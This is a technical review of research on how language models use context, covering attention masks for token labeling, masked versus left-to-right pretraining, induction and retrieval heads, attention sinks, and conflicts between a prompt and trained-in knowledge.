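The most direct remedy is to remove the attention mask and fine-tune the model without it. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) did this with LLaMA-2-7B in *Label Supervised LLaMA Finetuning*. F1 rose from 74.8 to 93.2 on CoNLL-2003 and from 77.4 to 92.1 on OntoNotes, two standard collections for this task. With the mask in place, the 13-billion-parameter version scored about the same as the 7-billion one (74.1 and 77.7), as expected if the vectors lack the necessary information. The larger version of BERT, with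 about a twentieth of the parameters of LLaMA-2-7B, scored 92.8 and 89.3.

Removing the mask mattered much less for classifying whole texts. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 97.4% on one set of sentiment labels and fell from 62.3% to 60.5% on a finer-grained set. A left-to-right model can classify a text from the vector at the last token, which can draw on the entire text. When Li and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens instead, accuracy on the first set fell to 55.9% with the mask but was still 96.0% without it.

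A model trained with a mask has never used attention to later positions, so it has to learn how during fine-tuning, which doesn't always work. For Artetxe's 6.7-billion-parameter left-to-right model, allowing attention to later positions only at fine-tuning lowered average accuracy from 88.6% to 80.3%. But Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*, found a small benefit on a similar set of tasks. Average scores rose from 88.6 to 89.4 for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma-2 and from 90.4 to 90.9 for the 9-billion-parameter version. Li and colleagues blame small training sets for their own failures, since the finer-grained sentiment set had only 8,540 examples and the other had 67,300. That can't be the whole explanation, because some of Suganthan's tasks have fewer than 4,000 examples. The models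 and fine-tuning methods also differed, and none of these experiments isolates the cause.

Goto and colleagues leave the large model unchanged. They train a second, small model with 124 million parameters on reversed text, so that it predicts each token from the tokens after it. For each token, they join the two models' vectors end to end and train a classifier on the result:

$$h_i=[\overrightarrow{h}_i\,;\,\overleftarrow{h}_i]$$

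In "Jones Medical completes acquisition", the forward model's vector for "Jones" can draw only on "Jones", while the backward model's vector can also draw on the words that follow. Adding the backward model raised F1 on CoNLL-2003 by more than 10 points for both GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, and corrected the label of "Jones". The same backward model works with any large model that splits text into the same tokens. The method needs only the large model's final vectors and one extra run of a small model. However, it combines the left and right contexts only in the classifier, whereas a masked model can combine them in every layer.

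### Reading the input twice

A third method changes the input. Ewais, Hashish and Ali (2026), in *Just Pass Twice*, give a left-to-right model the text, a separator, and then the same text again. In "The bank was covered in reeds [separator] The bank was covered in reeds", the first "bank" has the same vector it would have without the repetition, but the second can attend to "reeds" in the first copy. A prompt that repeats its question after a long document relies on the same effect.

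The full procedure has the following steps:

1. The user writes a definition of each type of name. A separate model turns each definition into a vector $p_j$, which the system can store and reuse. "Not part of a name" gets a definition too.
2. The language model receives the list of types and definitions, followed by the two copies of the text, and processes everything in a single run.
3. The system discards the vectors of the first copy. It keeps the final-layer vectors of the second copy, and a small network converts each into a vector $t_i$ of 256 numbers. Another small network does the same for the definitions.
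4. A score measures how well token $i$ fits type $j$, where $W$ is a learned matrix and $b_j$ a learned constant:

$$s_{ij}=t_i^{\top}Wp_j+b_j$$

5. Each token gets the type with the highest score, and neighbouring tokens of the same type become one name.

Ewais and colleagues used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They kept the original weights fixed and trained added components, less than 2% of the model's size, on annotated Wikipedia text. They then tested the system on seven other datasets without training on them.

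The 4-billion-parameter system, which reads the text twice, reached an average F1 of 70.9, while a version trained to read it only once reached 55.7. Unfamiliar input can't explain the difference, because each version was trained on the kind of input it received. But a second reading also gives the network more computation per word, and the comparison doesn't separate this from the effect of seeing the text after the word. That text is probably the main cause, because Li's and Goto's methods produced gains of similar size without a second reading. Replacing the type definitions with bare type names also lowered the score, to 58.3.

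Doubling a text doubles the computation done separately at each position and roughly quadruples the computation for attention. With a left-to-right mask, a text of 100 tokens has 5,050 pairs of positions between which information can move, and a text of 200 tokens has 20,100. The longest text that fits is also less than half as long, because the definitions take up space too. Ewais and colleagues suggest splitting long documents into pieces, but each word is then processed with context only from its own piece.

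Even so, the method is much faster than having a model write out a list of names, because a transformer processes all the input tokens in parallel but produces output one token at a time. On a dataset of political text, the 4-billion-parameter system took 90 seconds and had an F1 score of 76.4. UniNER-7B, which writes out its answers, took 1,970 seconds and scored 66.9. GLiNER-L, a much smaller system with bidirectional attention, took 33 seconds and scored 72.6. The paper's speed comparison makes the differences in F1 look larger, because it lists the new system's scores on political text beside the other two systems' averages over all seven datasets (61.8 and 60.9).

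### Models trained on the same data

BERT and LLaMA-2 differ in size, age and training data, so comparing them reveals little about the value of masked training itself. Two projects in 2025 trained masked models and left-to-right models on the same text. For *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters, using 100 billion tokens for most of the main ones. They then fine-tuned all the models, including those trained from left to right, with attention open in both directions.

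Masked training usually gave better results than left-to-right training. The advantage was largest when the model had to mark the answer to a question in a passage. But on token labeling, left-to-right training did equally well, and at 610 million parameters it did substantially better. Together with Li's results, this suggests that a model needs access to the text after a word when it labels that word, but can learn to use that text during fine-tuning.

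Left-to-right training also did better early on, and with a fixed training budget, starting with it and switching to masked training later worked best. Using left-to-right training for the first quarter of the steps reliably beat masked training alone. A likely reason is that these masked models learned from only 20% to 50% of the tokens rather than all of them.

Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) provide some support for this explanation in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*. They adapted ModernBERT, a recent masked model, to biomedical text. Training it from left to right for a while before returning to masked training improved results by 1.2 to 2.8 points on French tasks and 0.3 to 0.8 points on English ones, compared with masked training alone with the same data and computing power. The left-to-right phase mostly changed the lowest layers, and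 freezing these layers during that phase removed the benefit.

Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, are less optimistic about switching a left-to-right model to open attention. They trained pairs of models with 17 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 2 trillion tokens, with the models in each pair differing only in their objective and attention mask. They then trained the finished left-to-right models further to predict hidden tokens from the text on both sides. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a converted model with 1 billion parameters still did worse than a 400-million-parameter model that had used masked training throughout.

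Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, by contrast, found that additional masked training improved a finished left-to-right model more than a finished masked model. The two results may be compatible, because the experiments differed. Both projects used about 50 billion tokens for the additional training, but that was half the original training in one project and about a fortieth in the other. Weller and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, and used a variant of the masked objective that predicts a hidden token from the vector at the position before it.

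### Filling longer gaps

A gap of several words is harder to fill than a gap of one, because the inserted words must fit one another as well as the text on both sides. Scoring every candidate is no longer practical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion two-token sequences.

One solution is to train a left-to-right model on documents with the missing passage moved to the end, so that the text on both sides of the gap comes before the passage the model has to generate. *Meet in the Middle* (Nguyen, Karampatziakis and Chen, 2023) instead trains a forward and a backward model together and encourages their predictions to agree. To fill a gap, the forward model continues from the text before it, and the backward model works back from the text after it. The forward model can also be used alone as an ordinary left-to-right model.

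Diffusion language models extend masked training to write whole texts. During training, the share of hidden tokens varies from almost none to all of them, whereas BERT's is fixed. To write a text, the model starts with every position hidden and predicts all of them at once. It keeps some of the predictions, often the most confident ones, and predicts the remaining positions again using the kept words as context. It repeats this until no position is hidden. The model can therefore choose a noun before its article, while a left-to-right model must choose "a" or "an" before it has chosen the next word.

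Xiao and Zhu point out that left-to-right prediction is a special case of masked prediction, in which everything to the right is hidden. A diffusion model learns from many other patterns of hidden tokens as well. XLNet, an earlier model that Artetxe and colleagues discuss, also learned to predict tokens in many orders, but one at a time.

### Why separate predictions may not fit together

Suppose a model has to fill both gaps in "The waiter brought ___ ___" with "hot" or "cold" followed by "tea" or "beer". Suppose the true probabilities are 0.4 each for "hot tea" and "cold beer", and 0.1 each for "cold tea" and "hot beer", so each word on its own has a probability of 0.5. A diffusion model that fills both gaps in the same step chooses the words independently, so it produces "hot beer" with a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 instead of 0.1. Filling one gap at a time avoids this error but takes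 more steps.

Even then, the predictions may contradict one another. Suppose that in the true distribution, "tea" makes "hot" 80% likely and "hot" makes "tea" 80% likely, and the same is true of "beer" and "cold". A trained model might get three of these probabilities right but, given "cold", assign 50% each to "tea" and "beer".

No distribution over the four phrases can produce all these predictions. Let the probability of "cold tea" be $p$. Given "tea", "hot" is four times as likely as "cold", so "hot tea" has probability $4p$. Given "hot", "tea" is four times as likely as "beer", so "hot beer" has probability $p$. Given "beer", "cold" is four times as likely as "hot", so "cold beer" has probability $4p$. It follows that, given "cold", the probability of "beer" must be

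$$\frac{4p}{4p+p}=0.8$$

but the model's prediction is 0.5.

As a result, the probability of a phrase depends on the order in which the model fills the gaps. If it fills in "cold" first, the probability of "cold beer" is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it fills in "beer" first, the probability is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. A model with perfect predictions would produce the same probability in either order, because all its predictions would come from the true distribution. Masked training rewards accurate predictions but doesn't directly require them to be consistent with each other. A left-to-right model can be just as inaccurate, but it can't have this inconsistency, because it predicts words in only one order and the chain rule combines those predictions into a single distribution.

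## How does information from the context reach the word being judged?

Input ablation can show that a model used a word, but not which attention heads carried the information to the position where the model makes its prediction. Researchers understand this route best in cases where the model copies earlier text. For example, when a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the text reaches "Mrs" again, a left-to-right model gives "Dursley" a high probability.

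### The induction mechanism

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers can continue any sequence of the form A B … A with B. For example, if "Mrs" and "Dursley" are each a single token and "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared, the heads can continue a later "Mrs" with "Dursley".

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at every position attends to the position just before it and copies the identity of the token there. The vector at "Dursley" now records that "Mrs" came before it.
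2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Mrs" produces a query that matches the keys of positions preceded by "Mrs". "Dursley" has such a key, so it receives most of the weight.
3. The value at "Dursley" carries the identity of that token, and the head's output raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token.

The procedure is the same whatever A and B are, so it also works for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training.

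The previous-token head is necessary because the key at "Dursley" has to reflect the token before it, and in the first layer a key depends only on its own token and position. An ordinary one-layer model therefore can't have induction heads. Olsson and colleagues tested whether this matters by mixing each position's key with the previous one:

$$k'_j=\lambda k_j+(1-\lambda)k_{j-1}$$

where each head learns its own $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. To see how well a model uses context, they measured how much lower its loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This gap never grows much in an ordinary one-layer model. With mixed keys it did, and in deeper models it grew earlier in training than usual.

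### Do induction heads cause copying?

To find induction heads, researchers give a model a sequence of random tokens followed by a copy of the same sequence. At each token in the copy, an induction head should attend to the token that came next the first time. The average attention weight it puts there is its prefix-matching score. This score measures where a head attends but not what it does with the information there.

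Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Over the same period, the loss gap between the 50th and 500th tokens grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. The models also became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" on the first page of *Harry Potter*, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs". In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the loss gap. Olsson and colleagues had no such experiments for their large models, where the evidence was mainly that the induction heads appeared at the same time as the loss gap grew.

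In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) removed attention heads from two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one task, the prompt gave ten four-letter sequences, labelled "Foo" if they had a pattern such as "A B A B" and "Bar" if they were random, and then a new sequence for the model to label. Llama-3-8B was right 91.3% of the time. Removing the 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores reduced this to 51.5%, about chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers reduced it to 79.7%.

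Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. Accuracy fell to 58.7%, so most of the damage came from losing this attention pattern.

In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on synthetic token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, so it apparently had some other way to predict the sequences.

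Removing a single head can understate the mechanism's importance. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that several induction heads form in the same network and add their effects together, each drawing on several previous-token heads. Copying also depends on more than the heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares removing the strongest induction head with removing the part of the same layer that processes each position separately. Across eight small models, removing that part harmed copying about as much as removing the head, or more.

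### Copying meanings

Matching one token at a time doesn't explain how a model translates a list of words, since a word and its translation can have different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words. They reasoned that a head carrying an entire word should raise the probability of the word's second token before the model has produced the first. They patched each head's output from a text that contained the word into one that didn't, and measured this probability.

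Concept induction heads overlap little with the heads that copy single tokens. Suppose a model is about to repeat "windowpane", which it reads as the tokens "window", "p" and "ane". The token-copying heads attend to "window", the next token to copy. The concept induction heads attend to "ane", where the model has already combined the three tokens.

Removing concept heads from Llama-2-7B made it worse at translating and producing synonyms, but not at copying verbatim. Without its token heads, the model couldn't repeat nonsense but could still translate. With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it had been told to repeat, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop in a different form with the same meaning. The separation between the two kinds of heads was less clear in a fourth model, Pythia-6.9B.

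### Learning a task from examples

Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model can answer "Cairo", which it can't copy because the word isn't in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might still account for most of a model's ability to learn from context, including on tasks like this.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argue that a different kind of head, the function-vector head, matters more. Its output represents the task the examples share, such as naming a country's capital. To find these heads, they average a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then insert this average while the model processes a prompt with shuffled answers, and check whether the correct answer becomes more likely.

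In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy on such tasks far more than removing induction heads did. Some heads score highly on both measures, so Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads again but kept any that were among the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads.

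The results conflict less than they seem to. Olsson's evidence concerns the loss gap between early and late tokens, and Yin and Steinhardt confirm that induction heads affect this gap more than function-vector heads do in all but the smallest models. Crosbie and Shutova measured accuracy, but when they disabled induction heads, they didn't exclude those that also served as function-vector heads. The answers in their tasks, "Foo" and "Bar", also appeared in the prompt, so a head could copy them from there.

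None of these experiments shows whether a model must learn to copy before it can learn other tasks from examples. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by training a 1-billion-parameter model in the usual way and another with no training signal from tokens that an induction head could predict. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" has occurred earlier in a text, the second "Dursley" does not count towards the loss. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss.

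After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the altered model. A third model, for which Şahin and colleagues excluded the same number of tokens at random, scored 93.5%, so the smaller number of tokens doesn't explain the difference.

The altered model still learned tasks whose answers weren't in the prompt. When the examples never included the right answer, it averaged 22.1% over 34 tasks, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model. When the examples could include the answer, the altered model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. Some of the ordinary model's success therefore seems to have come from copying answers. The results show that a model doesn't need strong copying to learn other tasks, but weak copying might still help, since the altered model kept some weak induction heads. The main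 results also come from only one training run per method.

### Retrieving facts from distant text

A question about a long document rarely repeats the words just before the answer, so the simple A B … A pattern may not occur. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied such cases by hiding a sentence in an unrelated text and asking language models about it. One sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco.

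They counted a head as copying a token if the head's highest attention weight fell on that token in the hidden sentence just as the model was producing it. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copies, the head's retrieval score is

$$\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

so a head that copies nine out of ten tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, their threshold for a retrieval head.

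This score also depends on attention, so the researchers tested the heads by disabling them and giving the models new hidden sentences to find. With the 50 strongest retrieval heads disabled, about 5% of all heads, every model scored below 50 out of 100. Disabling random heads did much less damage. With only some retrieval heads disabled, a model might include the sandwich in its answer but leave out the park. With all of them disabled, it wrote fluent but invented answers, such as a recommendation to visit the Golden Gate Bridge.

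The effect extends to more realistic tasks. Disabling retrieval heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct worsened its answers to questions about recent news articles. It had little effect on exam questions that the model answered directly from trained-in knowledge, but did harm when the model wrote out its reasoning first, which requires looking back at the question. (Other heads influence whether the context or trained-in knowledge wins when the two conflict, a matter for the next section.)

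Models seem to develop retrieval heads well before they can process long texts. Llama-2-7B originally accepted about 4,000 tokens, and when it was trained further to accept 80,000, largely the same heads did the retrieving. The correlation between heads' retrieval scores before and after such training was above 0.8, compared with less than 0.1 between unrelated models.

### Attention that collects on the first token

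When Wu's models invented an answer, their retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input. Many heads do this even when that token isn't relevant, a pattern known as an attention sink. A common explanation is that softmax weights have to add up to 1, so a head must still put its weight somewhere when no token is relevant. In a left-to-right model, every position can attend to the first token.

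If this is right, a large weight on the first token may mean the head is contributing almost nothing. Feucht and colleagues therefore multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector and rescale the results to add to 1. Suppose the first token has a weight of 0.9 and a value of length 0.1, while a name has a weight of 0.1 and a value of length 2. The products are 0.09 and 0.20, so the name's share rises from 10% to 69%.

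A sink can still matter when its value is zero. Suppose the first token has a weight of 0.90 and two other tokens have 0.06 and 0.04. Setting the first token's value to zero leaves the other two weights unchanged, while blocking attention to it raises them to 0.60 and 0.40. The first intervention tests whether the head uses information stored at the sink, and the second also tests whether the sink limits the information coming from other tokens. Wu and colleagues tried neither, so their observation can't establish whether attention to the first token caused the invented answers or merely accompanied a failed search.

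Sinks can also distort averages. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured mean attention at different distances, relative to its level five tokens back. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, mean attention fell to 13% of that level at 95 tokens, then jumped to 367% at exactly 100 tokens because their sampling at that distance happened to include the first token of the text. They left that distance out of their analysis.

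### Left and right of a repeated token

In "C A B … A", an induction head retrieves B, the token after the earlier A. Retrieving C, the token before that A, should be no harder for a transformer, because the previous-token head has already stored C in the vector at the earlier A. A later head only has to attend to that A and copy C. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) calls this later head an anti-induction head.

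Veitsman and colleagues support this with a proof about C-RASP, a formal programming language that approximates what transformers can learn to do on inputs longer than their training examples. For each of their tasks, either both the left and right versions can be written in C-RASP or neither can.

Veitsman and colleagues tested pretrained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion, on strings of 10 to 50 letters and digits. All of them retrieved the token to the right of a given character more accurately than the one to its left, and copied strings forwards better than backwards. The gap remained when the prompt contained only examples, without words such as "left" or "right". It was smaller in larger models and in versions trained to follow instructions, but it didn't disappear.

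The same weakness appeared in a practical task. Llama 3 models could list software changes in their original order almost perfectly, but did worse when they had to reverse the list.

Fine-tuning largely removed the gap in GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. After training on strings of up to 100 characters, the model perfectly retrieved tokens on either side of a unique character in strings of 101 to 200 characters. Training on forward copying strengthened its induction heads, and backward copying strengthened its anti-induction heads. Disabling the induction heads ruined forward copying but barely affected backward copying, and disabling the anti-induction heads had the reverse effect, which confirmed that these heads were responsible.

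The asymmetry therefore seems to come from training rather than from a limit of the architecture. Predicting the next token often rewards a model for finding what followed an earlier occurrence, and much less often for finding what preceded it. Şahin's experiment supports this explanation, since changing which tokens counted towards the loss drastically weakened copying in a model of the same design. But Veitsman and colleagues didn't analyse the pretraining data. They also fine-tuned only GPT-2, so their results don't show whether the same fine-tuning would close the gap in Llama 3 or Qwen2.5.

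Architecture also affects which heads develop. The models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) have a built-in component for copying. At 1.7 billion parameters, they copied random sequences better than ordinary models but had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. Models seem to develop induction heads during training when they have no easier way to copy.

With fine-tuning, GPT-2 could learn to retrieve the neighbour of a repeated character's first occurrence in longer strings, but not reliably that of its last. The theory predicts this difference. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 had a related problem when copying meaningless Latin-like paragraphs of about 500 tokens. Almost all the errors began after a token that had more than one continuation in the paragraph. In one case, "magnam" should have ended the sentence, but the model continued with "velit", which had followed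 "magnam" earlier. An induction head that matches only the last token can't distinguish between these two cases.

### Does attention weight show what a model uses?

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights show what influenced a model's output, though people often read them that way. Dangal and Shakya trace the dispute to work on text classifiers. Jain and Wallace found that changing the attention weights often had little effect on predictions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention could still have some value as an explanation.

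Dangal and Shakya tested the inference in left-to-right models by increasing attention to function words, which they define to include articles, prepositions and punctuation. They added a constant to the attention score of each of these tokens before the softmax. The largest constant they tried was 2, which multiplies the exponential of a token's score by about 7.4. After rescaling, mean attention to function words five tokens back rose by only 16% in OPT-1.3B, from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B, from 0.0112 to 0.0139.

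More attention did not consistently help. GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 percentage points. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and lost 0.3 points at 40 to 90, for a net effect of about zero.

These are small models without instruction training, and the LLaMA results come from only two random seeds, so a real effect could have gone unnoticed. Dangal and Shakya also verified the shift in attention at only one distance, five tokens. At longer distances, attention sinks might have absorbed the change.

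The intervention was also untargeted, because it added the same constant in every head and layer. Extra weight on "the" doesn't help an induction head that needs to attend to "Dursley". When Crosbie and Shutova instead blocked a specific pattern in specific heads, accuracy fell sharply. Together, the experiments are evidence against inferring importance from average attention, but not evidence that where individual heads attend is unimportant.

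Dangal and Shakya go further and conclude that function words contribute through what the network computes at their positions, not through the attention they receive. But the two are linked, because what the network computes at a comma can affect a later position only if some head attends to the comma or to another position that has already taken in the information. A small attention weight may be enough, and increasing it may not help.

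Dangal and Shakya also argue that the decline of attention with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves information. They gave models four sentences about invented names and checked how often the right name ranked above the other three, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials, LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10.0%. But mean attention at that distance had fallen by 82% in OPT, 90% in LLaMA and 92% in GPT-2, so the models with smaller declines retrieved better, as one would expect if the decline did predict retrieval. A comparison of three models of different sizes and designs can't settle the question.

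The results within one model fit their view better. OPT's success rate rose from 36.0% at a distance of 10 tokens to 84.0% at 80, while its mean attention fell steeply. However, increasing the distance also moved the four sentences further apart, which may have made the names easier to distinguish.

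## What happens when the context contradicts what the model learned in training?

In Wu and colleagues' tests with hidden sentences, the answer appeared only in the text. A harder case is a prompt such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The context supports "London", but the model's trained-in knowledge (what it can state without the context) supports "Warsaw". Researchers have reached seemingly opposite conclusions about which answer models usually give.

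### How far a context moves an answer

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, define a persuasion score for a context $c$ and a question $q$ about a particular entity:

$$\psi(c,q)=\sum_a p(a\mid c,q)\,\log\frac{p(a\mid c,q)}{p(a\mid q)}$$

The sum runs over all possible answers $a$. The score is 0 if the context changes nothing, and it grows as the two distributions move apart. Suppose a model normally gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9 and "London" 0.1, and the false sentence changes these to 0.3 and 0.7. With logarithms to base 2, the score is

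$$0.3\log_2\frac{0.3}{0.9}+0.7\log_2\frac{0.7}{0.1}\approx -0.48+1.97=1.49\ \text{bits}$$

Du and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 1.03 for the same case.

The susceptibility score describes the question instead of the context. It is the average persuasion score over all contexts, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$\chi(q)=\sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c,q)$$

This works only if $p(a\mid q)$ is the model's average answer over those contexts, rather than its answer to the question without any context. Suppose ten contexts are equally likely. One is the sentence about London, and each of the other nine gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.967, so its average probability is 0.9. The nine score about 0.05 bits each, and the question's susceptibility is 0.19 bits.

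The persuasion score measures how far a context moves the model's answer but ignores the direction. A sentence about London that made the model answer "Paris" could score as highly as one that made it answer "London". *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how far a context moves the distribution over answers towards a chosen target.

Du and colleagues applied their scores to Pythia, a family of openly released models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Half of the entities in their questions were real, and GPT-4 had made up the rest. In 73 of 122 types of open question, the 6.9-billion-parameter model's answers were significantly less susceptible to context when the entities were real. The smallest model showed no such difference, perhaps because it had learned little about the real entities in training. Adding "Definitely" to a claim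 made it more persuasive for most yes–no questions but for few open ones.

### Why the early results disagree

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) swapped names in passages and tested T5 models fine-tuned to answer questions from a passage. When they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a passage about the First World War, a model still answered that the United States had fought Germany. They counted only questions the model had answered correctly before the swap. A model fine-tuned on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, kept the original answer up to 20% of the time, while one fine-tuned on questions about news articles kept it up to 75% of the time. Many other answers matched neither name.

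To leave out those other answers, Longpre and colleagues also report a memorisation ratio:

$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of original answers and $p_s$ the share of substituted ones. For the model fine-tuned on Natural Questions, the ratio was 29.5% on the questions used in fine-tuning, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had never appeared in fine-tuning. Much of the resistance therefore came from answers learned during fine-tuning. The ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion on the questions used in fine-tuning.

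Fine-tuning can also teach a model to ignore its passages. Longpre's models resisted contradictory passages more when their training passages were less likely to contain the answer. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) trained a model with several passages per question and found ratios below 3.6% and 8.5% on two question sets.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, tested general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 without fine-tuning them. They used the following procedure:

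1. Ask the model a question without any context, and have it write out the background supporting its answer.
2. Choose a different answer and have ChatGPT write a fluent passage in support of it. One passage presents Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and mentions a royal palace there.
3. Use a separate model to check that each passage supports its answer.
4. Show the model its own background text, and discard the question if its answer changes.
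5. Show the model only the opposing passage and let it choose between the two answers and "uncertain".

The models mostly followed the fluent passage. When given two such passages, the eight models had memorisation ratios of 1.7% to 15.8% on questions about well-known and obscure entities, with ChatGPT at 3.7%. The models kept to their learned answers more often on some questions that required several steps of reasoning, where Vicuna-7B's ratio reached 44.9%.

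Xie and colleagues also tried swapping names in the text, and the same models then tended to keep their own answers. One altered text called London the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." Xie and colleagues conclude that models follow evidence if it is coherent. But the fluent passages also repeat the false claim and invent support for it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coherence.

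When the models received one passage for each side, they kept their own answers between 43.0% (ChatGPT) and 65.4% (GPT-4) of the time. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, although any reader with relevant knowledge should give some extra weight to the side that knowledge supports. Sensitivity to passage order was a clearer flaw. Llama2-7B kept its own answer 33.3% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 82.8% when that passage came last.

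### Three situations or many?

Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that the literature has mixed up three situations. If the model is given a single document, the outcome depends mainly on the document's quality. If the model's trained-in knowledge is also made explicit, for example because the model has already stated its answer, the outcome depends on how well the model knows the fact. If the instructions specify which source to use, they determine the outcome.

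Jeripity Venkata summarises the early disagreement by saying that models resisted the context 47% of the time in Longpre's experiments and agreed with it 96% of the time in Xie's. The 96% figure fits ChatGPT's result with two passages. In the original papers, resistance ranged from almost none to three quarters depending on the training data and the questions, and neither figure reflects that range.

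The new experiments used 450 questions, mostly about creative works, and inserted one false sentence, such as a claim that someone else directed a film. This table shows how often each model gave the false answer:

| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer, obscure facts | After its own answer, well-known facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
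| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

The last column comes from a subset of 100 questions. When instructed to use only the document, all five models did so essentially every time.

The first column complicates the claim about document quality. A single unsupported sentence changed almost every answer, so these models don't need a long, persuasive passage. The swapped names in earlier experiments may have failed to change answers because the rest of the passage still pointed to the original one. Jeripity Venkata didn't vary the coherence of the text and relies on the earlier papers for this part of the explanation.

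The comparison between the first column and the next two is also imperfect, because in the test with a previous answer, the user's second message began by announcing that a new source disagreed. That warning may account for some of the added resistance. When the user told GPT-5.5 in a single message what it had said before, without this warning or an actual earlier reply, the model still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time.

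Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested the first situation more broadly. They gave 31 models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, prompts like the one about Poland, using 47,299 combinations of country and false capital. According to the three-regime account, how well a model knows the fact should matter little. But 17 of the models gave the memorised capital instead of the false one clearly more often for countries that are mentioned frequently in ordinary text. Llama 4 Maverick showed the same pattern in Jeripity Venkata's results, following the lone sentence 94.7% of the time for obscure facts and 72.0% for well-known ones. Familiarity therefore affects some models even without a previous answer.

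The effect did not appear in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have learned even rare facts thoroughly because its training set was much larger. Another possibility is that their word-frequency counts don't match Qwen3's training data, which isn't public.

Wording had larger effects than the three-regime account suggests. Changing only the form of the question, for instance from "What is the capital of Poland?" to "Of course, the capital of Poland is", changed how often Qwen3-14B gave the memorised answer by 95 percentage points. The effect of further training after the initial next-token training varied between models. It made the memorised capital 41.4 points more likely on average in the instruction-following versions of Ministral-3, but 10.0 points less likely in Qwen3.

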